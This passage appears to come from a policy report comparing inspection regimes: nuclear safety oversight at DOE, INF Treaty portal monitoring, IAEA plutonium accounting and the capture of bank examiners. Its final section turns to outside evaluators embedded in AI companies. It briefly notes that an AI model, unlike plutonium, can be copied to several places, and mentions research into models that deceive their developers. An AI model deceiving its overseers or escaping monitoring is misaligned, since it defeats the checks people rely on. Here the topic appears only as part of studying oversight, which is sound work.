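Before leaving, Summers delegated to senior staff the power to demand reports from DOE. Some DOE officials have argued that the Board's lack of a quorum excuses the department from responding. The Board replied that DOE's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the Board has.

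The White House requested $45 million for the Board for the 2027 fiscal year, up from $42 million in 2026, so it does not appear to be trying to close the Board by cutting off its money. But as of November 2026 it had not nominated the members the Board needs, and empty seats weaken the Board without a vote in Congress.

When government funding lapsed in the autumn of 2025, DOE sent most of NNSA's federal employees home while contractors continued their nuclear work. The Board's staff kept monitoring that work, as DNFSB (2026) noted in a letter to the Secretary of Energy. The Board was one of the few federal bodies that did so during those weeks.

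### Who has to be listening

The fight over Order 140.1 is good evidence that publicity can work. The Board could not overrule DOE itself, but it held a public hearing and sent its objections to leaders of the congressional committees that authorize and fund DOE's weapons work. Less than two years after the order, Congress overruled DOE by changing the law.

Publicity seems to work less well on expensive or long-running problems. In June 2026 a fire broke out at Los Alamos in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling plutonium. According to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026), the Board told Congress that it was the fourth preventable glove box fire there since 2023. Federal officials say most of the glove boxes in the building lack the required automatic fire suppression. An agency with the NRC's powers could have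 ordered the laboratory to stop using the unprotected ones, whereas the Board can write another report, which may do little unless DOE or Congress pays to fix the problem.

In the current dispute, publicity has so far achieved little. Newspapers in several states covered the Board's July report, but DOE had not replied to it by the end of that month. In a November 20 letter, senators asked DOE's acting inspector general to investigate Project Velocity, including its effect on federal oversight (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Three days later, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

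## Foreign and international inspectors stationed at industrial plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has nothing to withhold in return when the Department of Energy refuses it access. Governments that inspect each other have more leverage. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, and each could have retaliated if the other had sent its monitors home. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no plants of its own to which it could refuse access, so it depends on states' continuing agreement to let it in.

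### Twenty centimetres

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in all, and to stop making them. The production ban was hard to check at a plant in the closed Soviet city of Votkinsk. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so the Americans had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

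Article XI of the treaty, in the *INF Treaty Text* (1987), gave each side the right to monitor the gates of one plant on the other's territory continuously until 13 years after the treaty took effect. The plants were Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah. The United States assembled no missile that could be confused with a banned one, so it offered Hercules for reciprocity. Until June 1987, Hercules had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile. According to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the American side had particularly insisted on portal monitoring. The United States in effect accepted Soviet monitors in Utah in exchange for sending Americans to Votkinsk.

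The article also allowed monitoring to end early. Both countries would lose the right to monitor if, after the second year, neither assembled a missile like the SS-25 for 12 months in a row. The Soviet Union could therefore have ended monitoring at both plants, but only by giving up one of its most modern missiles.

### Sorting the traffic

Each side could station up to 30 monitors, who worked in shifts around the clock. They could patrol the fence and watch every exit, but they could not enter the plant. All large cargo had to leave through a single gate. The treaty allowed no more than two other exits, which the monitors could fit with sensors. It also banned aircraft from landing inside the fence except in an emergency.

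At Magna, the Soviet monitors looked for anything as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. (A later agreement lowered the length threshold to 3.25 metres.) Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left in a typical week, and any too small to hold such a stage could drive on. If a vehicle was large enough, the Americans had to declare whether it held a missile or missile stage of that size. If it held something else, they had to show that no banned stage was hidden inside. For the first year or so, the Soviet team measured vehicles with a tape and a fixed rod.

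At Votkinsk, the Americans could weigh, measure and X-ray any canister declared to contain a missile. They could also choose eight canisters a year to open. If 80 missiles left the plant in a year, a single disguised SS-20 would have had a 10% chance of being in an opened canister. If ten of the 80 were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 67%. Opening canisters was therefore unlikely to catch one illegal missile, but it was a fairly good way to deter the Soviet Union from building a useful number of them.

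Contractors from the Hughes Technical Services Company filled up to 23 of the 30 American posts. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse on the team, told Harahan that everyone also took 12-hour shifts watching the traffic. The Americans lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a day ahead to go out, and went only with an escort. The Soviet team in Utah had an apartment complex with a swimming pool and tennis court, for which the Soviet government agreed to pay $1.6 million.

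### What Hercules had to give up

The treaty bound the US government, not Hercules, but the company had a strong reason to cooperate because it made rocket motors for the American military. The Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency to run the American side of the treaty. The agency worked with Hercules to put a two-mile double fence around the 185 acres the treaty covered, and the government built a separate road for large cargo. All the plant's employees received training in the treaty and in security.

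Hercules protected its secrets mainly by keeping the monitors outside. From the gate, they could learn the length of a rocket motor but not how the company mixed its propellant. The Soviet team could have installed an X-ray machine but chose not to. American escorts always accompanied the monitors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", as the agency's director, Roland Lajoie, put it. Lajoie praised Hercules for cooperating, though Harahan notes that the cooperation followed a difficult start.

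Utah Senator Orrin Hatch predicted that the Soviet monitors would be trained intelligence agents, and worried about other defence firms within their permitted 31-mile travel radius, according to Deseret News' *Work done — Russian inspectors to go home*. The United States later relaxed the travel rules enough for monitors to visit Utah's national parks with an escort. Alliant Techsystems, which owned the plant by the time monitoring ended, declined to comment, so the public account of the monitoring at Magna comes mostly from the agency that ran the programme.

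### The railcar that would not be X-rayed

The American X-ray machine at Votkinsk, CargoScan, was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the monitors arrived. The US government had always considered it critical. In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about the safety of the X-rays, the storage of the images on magnetic tape and the procedures for operating the machine jointly.

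On March 1, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The American commander, Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, and the Soviet side refused. By agreement, the railcar waited in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, while the two governments discussed the matter. On March 9, Soviet officials said they were moving it out. Peterson objected and asked them to open the canister, which they did. Two more missile railcars left that day after the Americans inspected them by hand but did not X-ray them.

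Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical changes. By the end of March, the machine was scanning railcars.

The monitors could not hold a train. They could record a violation and report it to Washington, which then had to resolve it through diplomacy. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, finds that whether such disputes were resolved often depended more on politics than on technology, and above all on whether the parties still wanted arms control. In March 1990 both sides still wanted it, and they were negotiating a larger treaty on long-range missiles. It also helped that the Americans had more than one way to check. They had the right to open a canister, so they got an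 answer about the first railcar even without the X-ray.

### After thirteen years

The right to monitor expired on May 31, 2001, and the Russian team left Utah. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the treaty on long-range missiles. They could no longer X-ray the canisters, but they recorded a unique identifier on each missile, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. START also gave Russia the right to monitor a different plant in Utah, but Russia did not use that right, the Arms Control Association reported. It lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States announced that it had stopped making the missile assembled there.

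The INF Treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew, citing Russian violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) traces the dispute over a cruise missile. Keeping the monitors in place would not have settled it, because the treaty provided for portal monitoring only at plants that made ballistic missiles. Lajoie had conceded in 1988 that on-site inspection under the treaty was "not an anytime/anywhere regime".

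### Keeping accounts of plutonium

The IAEA's inspectors at civilian nuclear plants look for missing nuclear material, which is much easier to hide than a missile. The agency's standard agreement with states, INFCIRC/153, requires each government to report to the IAEA on the material in its plants, and inspectors then verify those reports.

Their main method is material accounting, which works like an audit of a warehouse. The IAEA divides a plant into areas and chooses points where it can measure what enters and leaves each one. From time to time, the operator takes stock. The amount missing is:

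*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose an area starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 1,100. The books show that 400 kilograms should remain. If the operator finds only 396, four kilograms are unaccounted for. They might be in a bomb programme, but they might also be stuck to the inside of a pipe, or the scales might be slightly wrong.

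Inspectors compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count items, watch instruments being calibrated and take samples for independent analysis. Some plants are easier to audit than others. At a plant that makes reactor fuel, inspectors can count the finished fuel assemblies but have to weigh and sample the powder used to make them.

Containment and surveillance reduce the inspectors' work. If the seal on a store is unbroken and the camera facing it shows that nobody has entered, inspectors do not need to measure everything inside again. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), which carries out inspections for the Japanese government, shares seals, cameras and measuring equipment with the IAEA.

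On routine inspections, inspectors may see the plant's records but may visit only strategic points, the places the state and the IAEA have agreed on. The state can also ask the IAEA to treat a commercially sensitive step as a closed box. At an enrichment plant, which raises the proportion of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, inspectors might measure the uranium entering and leaving the box without studying the machines. This is a form of portal monitoring inside the plant.

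### Thirty times the square root of E

INFCIRC/153 also limits how much the IAEA may inspect. Paragraph 80 sets a yearly maximum for each plant, in person-days or person-years of inspection. A person-day is up to eight hours of access by one inspector, and a person-year is 300 person-days. The maximum is based on *E*, the plant's stock or yearly throughput of nuclear material, whichever is greater, measured in effective kilograms. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For enriched uranium, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 1,000 tonnes enriched to 4% count as 1,600 effective kilograms.

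| Type of plant | Most routine inspection allowed in a year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | One-sixth of a person-year | 50 person-days |
| Other plant with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √*E* person-days, or 450 if that is more | *E* = 8,000: 2,683 person-days |
| Any other plant | One-third of a person-year + 0.4 × *E* person-days | *E* = 1,600: 740 person-days |

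These limits apply to plants with more than five effective kilograms. Smaller ones get at most one routine inspection a year.

For a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, the limit of 30 × √*E* is about 2,683 person-days a year. Keeping one inspector on site at all hours takes three person-days a day, or 1,095 a year, so the limit would allow two inspectors around the clock, with nearly 500 person-days left over. The full limit equals about 21,500 hours, more than ten times the yearly baseline inspection at an American nuclear power plant before the cuts of 2026.

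Because of the square root, a plant with four times as much plutonium gets only twice as much inspection. This is hard to justify, because errors in measuring plutonium tend to grow with the amount measured, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. It would be reasonable if large plants differed from small ones only in having more boxes to check.

The figure is also a maximum. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed and to take into account how good the state's own accounting is.

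### Why a reprocessing plant needs constant watching

Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium. The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan was designed to separate about eight tonnes a year. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. A 1% measurement error over a year at such a plant would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so a yearly audit could not rule out a theft of that size.

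Critics think the problem is even worse. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a proposal to cut the plutonium threshold to one kilogram, about one-eighth of its present value. At that threshold, the same error would be enough for 80 bombs.

Balancing the accounts every month would help, because about 670 kilograms would pass through in that time and a 1% error would be around seven kilograms. An operator could still take a little each month, so inspectors also need to see whether the plant is running as declared. They need to be there at the right moments, because nobody can measure a tank of dissolved fuel again once it has moved down the pipes.

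*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson 2009) describes how the IAEA learned this gradually. The agency began its first inspections of a reprocessing plant in 1969, at a privately run plant in West Valley, New York. Inspectors lived nearby while the plant processed two batches of fuel, and came in for the important measurements. They mostly watched the operator's instruments and made their own record of the readings.

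A small German plant at Karlsruhe, which operated from 1971 to 1990, needed inspectors on duty or on call at all hours, although it produced only about 300 kilograms of plutonium a year. If *E* was also 300, the formula would allow about 520 person-days, less than half the number needed to keep one inspector there around the clock. That may be one reason some inspectors were only on call.

Karlsruhe was fairly easy to understand. The operator recorded levels in its tanks on paper charts, and inspectors copied the readings from 25 of them. Faking so many charts consistently would have been very difficult. The inspectors also found that the operator was filtering its samples before analysing them, which left out plutonium in undissolved bits of fuel. Ehinger and Johnson describe this as a measurement problem rather than a deception, but an inspector who saw only the final figures might have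 missed it.

Rokkasho is much larger, and Ehinger and Johnson call it the greatest challenge the IAEA had faced. The plant would produce too many samples to send elsewhere, and waiting weeks for a result might be too long. The IAEA and Japan have therefore jointly run a laboratory there since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. The laboratory was ready long before the plant, whose owner has repeatedly postponed its completion, as APLN's *Rokkasho Redux* describes.

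The inspectors' dependence on a single laboratory is a weakness. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes an agreement to use the operator's own laboratory if the inspectors' laboratory is out of action. This would keep the results coming, but the inspectors would then rely on the company they were checking.

Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the IAEA needs to be involved while engineers are still designing a plant. The agency once received details of a new plant only six months before it was due to operate, when the builders had already installed most of the pipes and tanks, so inspectors had to add their equipment afterwards.

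### Who may inspect, and how the duty reaches a private company

A state can reject an individual inspector proposed by the IAEA, or accept the inspector and withdraw its acceptance later. Iran used this right in September 2023 to exclude several experienced inspectors with expert knowledge of enrichment. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the IAEA's governing board can consider the matter. The INF Treaty similarly let either party reject a proposed portal monitor within 20 days simply by deeming that person unacceptable.

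A veto over individual inspectors can keep out spies, but it also lets a government remove the inspectors most likely to notice violations. A domestic regulator would lose much of its independence if companies could veto its inspectors.

The United States already has nuclear weapons, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require it to accept IAEA inspections. It volunteered for them under an agreement that took effect in 1980. The United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible civilian plants, excluding those of direct importance to national security, and the IAEA picks which ones to inspect. The IAEA has usually picked only a few.

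The agreement is between the US government and the IAEA, but many of the plants are private, so the NRC applies it to them through a set of rules, 10 CFR part 75. A selected plant must supply information about its design, keep accounts of its nuclear material, send reports and admit the inspectors. A company can ask to keep especially sensitive design information on its premises, where inspectors can read it. If a company turned the inspectors away, the NRC could penalize it as a licence holder, so the IAEA needs no power over the company.

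Hercules had no such licence from the agency that arranged its inspections, but the treaty named the plant, and the government that had signed it was the company's customer. In both cases, foreign inspectors got in because a domestic authority could pressure the firm.

### What a gate and a balance sheet can prove

Portal monitoring lets inspectors answer a narrow question clearly. A missile stage is large, comes in one piece and has a known length, so monitors who check everything big enough to hold one can say with considerable confidence that no SS-20 left Votkinsk by rail or road. They cannot say what was happening inside the plant, and a banned missile could in principle have stayed there, although it would be of little military use if it never left.

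Accounting for plutonium covers more of what happens inside a plant but gives a less certain answer. Someone could remove plutonium in small amounts, and at a large plant the normal measurement error may exceed the amount needed for a bomb. The IAEA cannot account for every gram, but it can conclude that it found no sign of diversion and that its seals, cameras and samples would probably have detected a large one.

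Both methods rely on a missile or a kilogram of plutonium being in only one place at a time, whereas an AI model is a computer file that can be in several. They also require inspectors to know which sites to watch. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, but only in states that have accepted it.

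## Regulatory capture, rotation and other safeguards of independence

An inspector who can go anywhere in a plant and stop its machines may still choose to be lenient with the firm. Under GAO's definition, this leniency counts as regulatory capture only if it results from something the firm or its industry did. That is hard to establish for a single decision. An inspector who rates a pump leak as minor may be captured, or may have examined the pump and honestly agreed with the plant's staff.

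Capture can come about in several ways, and each should leave a different trace.

| Route | What the inspector wants | What capture predicts and honest agreement does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of a job | A better-paid post in the industry | More leniency towards firms that later hire the inspector |
| Social identification | The friendship and respect of people at the firm | Findings jump when a stranger takes over, although the firm has not changed |
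| Dependence on the firm for information | The firm's continued cooperation | The inspector gets stricter after finding another source for the same facts |
| Pressure from superiors | A quiet life or a promotion inside the agency | Findings shrink between the first draft and the final letter, without new evidence |

Examiners can miss wrongdoing without being captured. At a hearing in November 2014, Senator Jeff Merkley asked why a Senate committee rather than the New York Fed's examiners had uncovered the secret accounts that the Swiss bank Credit Suisse ran for Americans. The New York Fed's president, William Dudley, replied that its examiners concentrated on whether banks were sound and had never devoted much effort to tax, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015). That may be a poor choice of priorities, but it would explain the failure without capture.

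### Going to work for a bank

Banks recruit examiners. Between 2015 and 2017, 86 OCC employees reported that they were leaving for a bank or its parent company. GAO found that 59 of them had heard about the job through a personal connection or an approach from someone at the bank, sometimes its chief executive.

In the best-known case, a Senate investigation reported in 2004 that the OCC's examiner in charge at Riggs Bank in Washington had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering. The examiner later took a job at Riggs. This fits the first prediction in the table, but one case cannot show how common this behaviour is.

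Studies of many careers give a more mixed picture. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of US banking regulators through their published CVs. More regulators left for the industry when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if banks used jobs to reward leniency. This is probably because banks most need people who understand the rules when regulators are enforcing them. That demand gives regulators a reason to be competent and perhaps strict, but also to keep the rules complicated. The study compared states and periods, so it could not rule out favours by individual examiners.

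In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied individual lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. Those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher on the companies they sued. But in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found the opposite at the US patent office, where examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and the patents seemed to be of lower quality.

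The difference may depend on who can see the work. SEC lawyers win cases in public, so being tough shows their skill to many potential employers. A patent examiner's leniency directly benefits the applicant firm. A resident inspector is probably closer to the patent examiner, because the inspected firm sees most of the inspector's work and few other employers do. Publishing inspection reports under the inspectors' names, as the NRC does, should help a little.

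Examiners can also do damage after they leave. The investment bank Goldman Sachs hired a former New York Fed examiner and assigned him to advise a bank that he had supervised and was temporarily barred from working for. In 2014 he obtained confidential supervisory documents about that bank from an old colleague. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid New York State $50 million.

### Beim's report and Segarra's recordings

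In 2009 Dudley asked David Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, to find out why the New York Fed had not seen the financial crisis coming. Beim worked through the summer with eight of its senior vice presidents. He later told the Senate Banking Committee that they had found officers too deferential to their superiors, and the whole organization "excessively deferential to the banks being supervised". People there put great weight on consensus. One supervisor told Beim that capture had set in within the first three weeks on the job.

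The study consisted largely of interviews with people looking back on a disaster, so it could not measure how much the deference had mattered. But the people interviewed were insiders criticizing their own institution to its president, who had asked for candour. If deference typically sets in within about three weeks, a five-year limit on postings would do little to prevent it.

Dudley told the senators that the New York Fed had carried out the "vast majority" of Beim's recommendations. It had put more senior people in charge of the teams at large banks, for example, and had made willingness to speak up part of examiners' annual reviews.

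Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with long experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in 2011 as one of a new group of expert examiners. The New York Fed placed her at Goldman Sachs and fired her after seven months, ProPublica reported. She had secretly made about 46 hours of recordings at work, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* used in their reporting in September 2014.

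Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to soften that finding, and she refused. This looks like the fourth route in the table, but Michael Silva, the most senior New York Fed official at Goldman, pointed out that the bank's code of conduct contained a section headed as a conflicts policy. The disagreement was partly about whether that section was good enough to count as a policy.

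In another episode, Goldman made a deal that helped the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalized. Silva called the deal "legal but shady", according to This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*. After a meeting with Goldman about it, one examiner suggested reassuring the bank that their questions were not necessarily criticism, so that it would keep volunteering information. The suggestion is unusually direct evidence of the third route. In NPR's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*, the ProPublica reporter Jake Bernstein explained that examiners get information more easily if they are friendly, but that friendliness can slide into deference.

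Goldman replied that Segarra's concerns were mistaken. Dudley told the senators that the New York Fed had examined the Santander deal in detail. Its lawyers thought the deal was legal, Spain's central bank did not object, and Goldman had to make clear to Santander that the Fed had not approved it. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit over her firing without deciding whether her account was true. The law she relied on protects people who report breaches of a law or regulation, but the Fed's expectations about conflicts policies were only guidance.

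The recordings are fairly convincing evidence that some examiners worried about upsetting the bank, but much weaker evidence that Goldman escaped a penalty it deserved. Dudley asked the senators to judge supervisors by how much stronger banks had become since 2009, but this is a poor test of independence. Banks held more capital largely because new rules required it, so the increase is little evidence of how examiners behave in a meeting.

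### The ninth draft

In its 2019 audit of the OCC, GAO looked for signs of pressure from superiors. It interviewed 69 people who supervised large banks and read the files of three examinations. In two of the three, examiners had proposed formal warnings (MRAs) that did not appear in the final letter to the bank. In one case, the files mentioned that the bank had begun to fix the problem and that another regulator planned to look at it, but not how the team had decided to drop the warning.

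File names showed that one final letter was the ninth draft. The first eight no longer existed, because the OCC's policy required teams to delete drafts.

Banks had several chances to influence a letter before it was final. Nearly half of the people GAO interviewed said their teams met informally with the bank about the findings before the official meeting. This is a sensible way to catch factual mistakes, but it also lets the bank bargain, and some bankers had bonuses that depended on avoiding warnings. Banks sometimes bypassed the examiners and went to OCC executives, who were not required to keep a record of these approaches. Six interviewees said some executives handled them personally and might not tell the team.

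GAO found that if superiors had been weakening findings to please banks, the OCC would have discarded much of the evidence, though GAO did not identify a captured examiner. The OCC objected that several people already reviewed each decision and that writing up every internal discussion would leave less time for supervision. That is a fair objection to taking minutes of meetings but a weak defence of deleting drafts, since OCC officials could not identify any cost or storage problem from keeping them. At one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, a scribe recorded any disagreement at the meetings where examiners settled their findings.

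The OCC has since changed its template so that examiners must explain why a proposed warning did not reach the final letter. According to GAO, the OCC has carried out seven of the nine recommendations. It still refuses to track the informal advice examiners give banks. As of October 2024, it had not finished a system to check for conflicts of interest when it assigns people to examinations.

The OCC also measured its risk of capture poorly. Until GAO's audit, it looked only at the tone of its press coverage and whether examiners were rotating on time, and a regulator that never upset its banks could have scored well on both.

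### The only NRC employee in town

The NRC staff's 1977 warning about the objectivity of lone residents concerned isolation more than time on site. Volgenau's paper described the risk as small for visiting inspectors and greater for those living near a cluster of plants. But it rated round-the-clock inspection as less risky than using a lone resident, even though it meant more than twice as many hours on site.

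The staff also worried that a resident might get drawn into the plant's decisions, even without befriending anyone there. An inspector who suggests a repair will find it awkward to criticize it later.

These judgements rested on little evidence beyond the two-inspector trial. The NRC planned to offer good pay and career prospects, so that residents would have less reason to please the plant. The special inspection teams would check the resident's work along with the plant's. The NRC later added a second resident at each plant, which deals with the isolation more directly.

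### Rotation limits and their exceptions

A rotation limit caps how long an inspector may stay at one firm or site. These limits vary widely, and some have large gaps.

| Position | Limit | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspector | Seven years until 2025, now longer | The NRC lengthened it because posts were hard to fill |
| OCC examiner in charge of a large bank | Five years | – |
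| OCC team leader at a large bank | Ten years | Moving to another team at the same bank restarts the clock |
| Other OCC large-bank examiners (2018) | None | The union contract left them outside the policy |
| New York Fed examiner (2014) | Three to five years | – |

An OCC team leader could therefore spend ten years on a bank's credit risk and another ten on its asset management. In August 2018 the OCC's policy covered only 23% of its large-bank staff. Its deputy comptrollers, who each oversaw several large banks, also had no limit, though they had held the job for an average of only three and a half years.

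The FDIC had a similar gap. A 2024 GAO report found that the examiners in charge of large banks had to rotate, but the case managers who supervised those banks could stay for years, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

Rotation sacrifices experience. Suppose an inspector needs *L* years to become fully effective and has to leave after *T* years. The share of the posting in which the inspector is fully effective is:

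*Effective share = (T − L) / T*

The second column below gives the formula's results when *L* is a year and a half. The formula treats a new inspector as useless until training ends, which is too harsh, so the third column assumes that usefulness grows steadily from zero over the first year and a half. The last column returns to the harsher assumption and adds capture, by supposing that the inspector becomes too friendly to be useful after four years.

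| Limit (*T*) | Effective share | With gradual learning | With capture after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 years | 70% | 85% | 50% |
| 7 years | 79% | 89% | 36% |

If inspectors are never captured, a longer limit is always better, but the gains shrink. Going from three years to five adds 20 percentage points, and going from five to seven adds about nine. If inspectors are captured after four years, the best limit is four years, at 62.5%. The right limit therefore depends on how quickly inspectors lose their independence. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the gap between Beim's three weeks and the OCC's ten years suggests how little is known about it.

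A regulator can avoid much of the loss of site knowledge that rotation causes by staggering its inspectors' postings. If a plant has two residents on three-year postings and the NRC replaces one of them every 18 months, one of the two will always have been there for at least a year and a half. But shorter postings require more recruits. With two residents at each of 55 plants, a three-year limit would mean filling about 37 posts a year, compared with 16 under a seven-year limit. An agency that already struggles to fill these posts, as the NRC does, therefore has a reason to choose the longer limit.

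### What happens when someone new arrives

No regulator appears to have tested rotation by moving some resident inspectors and leaving others in place. The nearest evidence comes from auditors.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supplied international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the same factory before. Real improvement at the factories may explain some of this difference, but social identification would also produce it.

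In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's financial audit must hand over to another partner after five years. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found that errors in companies' accounts were about as common after a change of partner as before, but that companies discovered and corrected more old errors after the change. New partners apparently noticed errors their predecessors had missed or let pass.

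Replacing the whole audit firm may be riskier than replacing the partner. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, and no more common after many years. A new firm has to start again without the colleagues and files that a new partner inherits. For resident teams, this suggests changing the leader regularly and letting other members stay longer, which is roughly what the OCC does.

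New supervisors may see a problem sooner but still need time to build the confidence to act on it. The team that took over supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 soon found weaknesses that its predecessor had not, though it was also a larger team, so a fresh perspective was only part of the reason. Officials then hesitated to overturn the earlier rating.

Rotation can also reveal capture that has already happened. One NRC resident in the 1970s reported only two violations in a year, and sending a different inspector for a few months would have been an easy way to find out why.

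### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period restricts where inspectors can work after they leave government. Under 12 USC 1820(k), which Congress passed after the Riggs case, anyone who was a bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their final year in government may not take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving. The rule does not cover most members of a large examination team.

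The FAA's equivalent, 49 USC 44711(d), lasts two years but lets a company hire an inspector or certification engineer who used to oversee it, as long as that person does not represent it before the FAA. The law binds the company rather than the former employee. It protects the FAA from lobbying by former colleagues but does little about inspectors who hope for a job at a company they oversee, because the company can still hire them.

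The best evidence that these rules affect behaviour comes from a general rule for senior federal employees. Those paid above a threshold, which was $164,004 at the OCC in 2018, may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) found that an unusual number of federal employees earned just below the threshold. Some were apparently giving up pay rises to avoid the restriction, and those who did so also tended to issue fewer and less costly rules. Officials clearly care about their next job, and they can avoid a limit that depends on salary.

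The OCC also checks an examiner's recent work if the examiner takes a job at a bank they have just examined. A colleague who covers another bank reads the files and looks for decisions that were too generous. The OCC carried out 16 of these reviews between 2015 and 2017, and one led to a referral to the Treasury's inspector general. GAO found three more departures for which the OCC did no review, even though the examiner had worked on the bank within the past year. These reviews cost little and do not stop anyone from changing jobs, but they can find only problems that show up in the files.

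### Second opinions, publicity and pay

The safeguard with perhaps the strongest evidence is a second reviewer from outside the team. State and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed timetable, so both see the same banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed where state regulators were more lenient. The paper found no sign that hopes of an industry job explained the leniency. State regulators seemed to worry more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources. An outside reviewer can therefore correct bias that doesn't come from corruption.

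In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just inside the legal limit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories had auditors assigned to them at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, and some of their measurements were repeated as a check. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment tested all these changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed.

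Publishing findings also seems to make regulators act. Until 1989, American bank regulators could keep their formal orders secret. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) found that after Congress required publication, regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner. Many banks were failing at the time, so the new law may not explain the whole change. Regulators also began to rely more on warning signs that the public could see, which could lead them to neglect hidden ones.

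The evidence that comparing firms protects independence is less direct. Dudley told the Senate Banking Committee that these comparisons guard against capture because examiners assigned to many different banks contribute to each judgement. The supervisory committee that made the most important decisions about the largest banks had 16 members, only three of them from the New York Fed. This should make it harder for one team to protect a bank it has become friendly with, but no study seems to have separated the effect on independence from the other benefits of comparing banks.

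No one appears to have compared teams that work inside a bank with teams that moved out. The New York Fed and the OCC made opposite choices, so a comparison might be possible, but the agencies differ in so many other ways that the results would be hard to interpret.

Higher pay would make an outside job less tempting, but a government cannot match the salaries at a large bank, let alone an AI company. There is better evidence about the effect of who pays for an inspection. In the supply-chain study, auditors found fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. Regulators such as the OCC and the NRC also get their funding from the firms they inspect, but those firms cannot choose their inspectors or refuse to pay after a bad report. These limits on firms probably matter more than how much inspectors earn.

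## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies in 2026

The outside evaluators who began working inside AI companies in 2026 came by invitation, on terms they negotiated with the companies.

Before that, most outside evaluators tested a model remotely, shortly before its release, without seeing how the company used or monitored it. OpenAI's testers also needed the company's approval before publishing anything, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from a lab that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that such tests come too late and that many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model.

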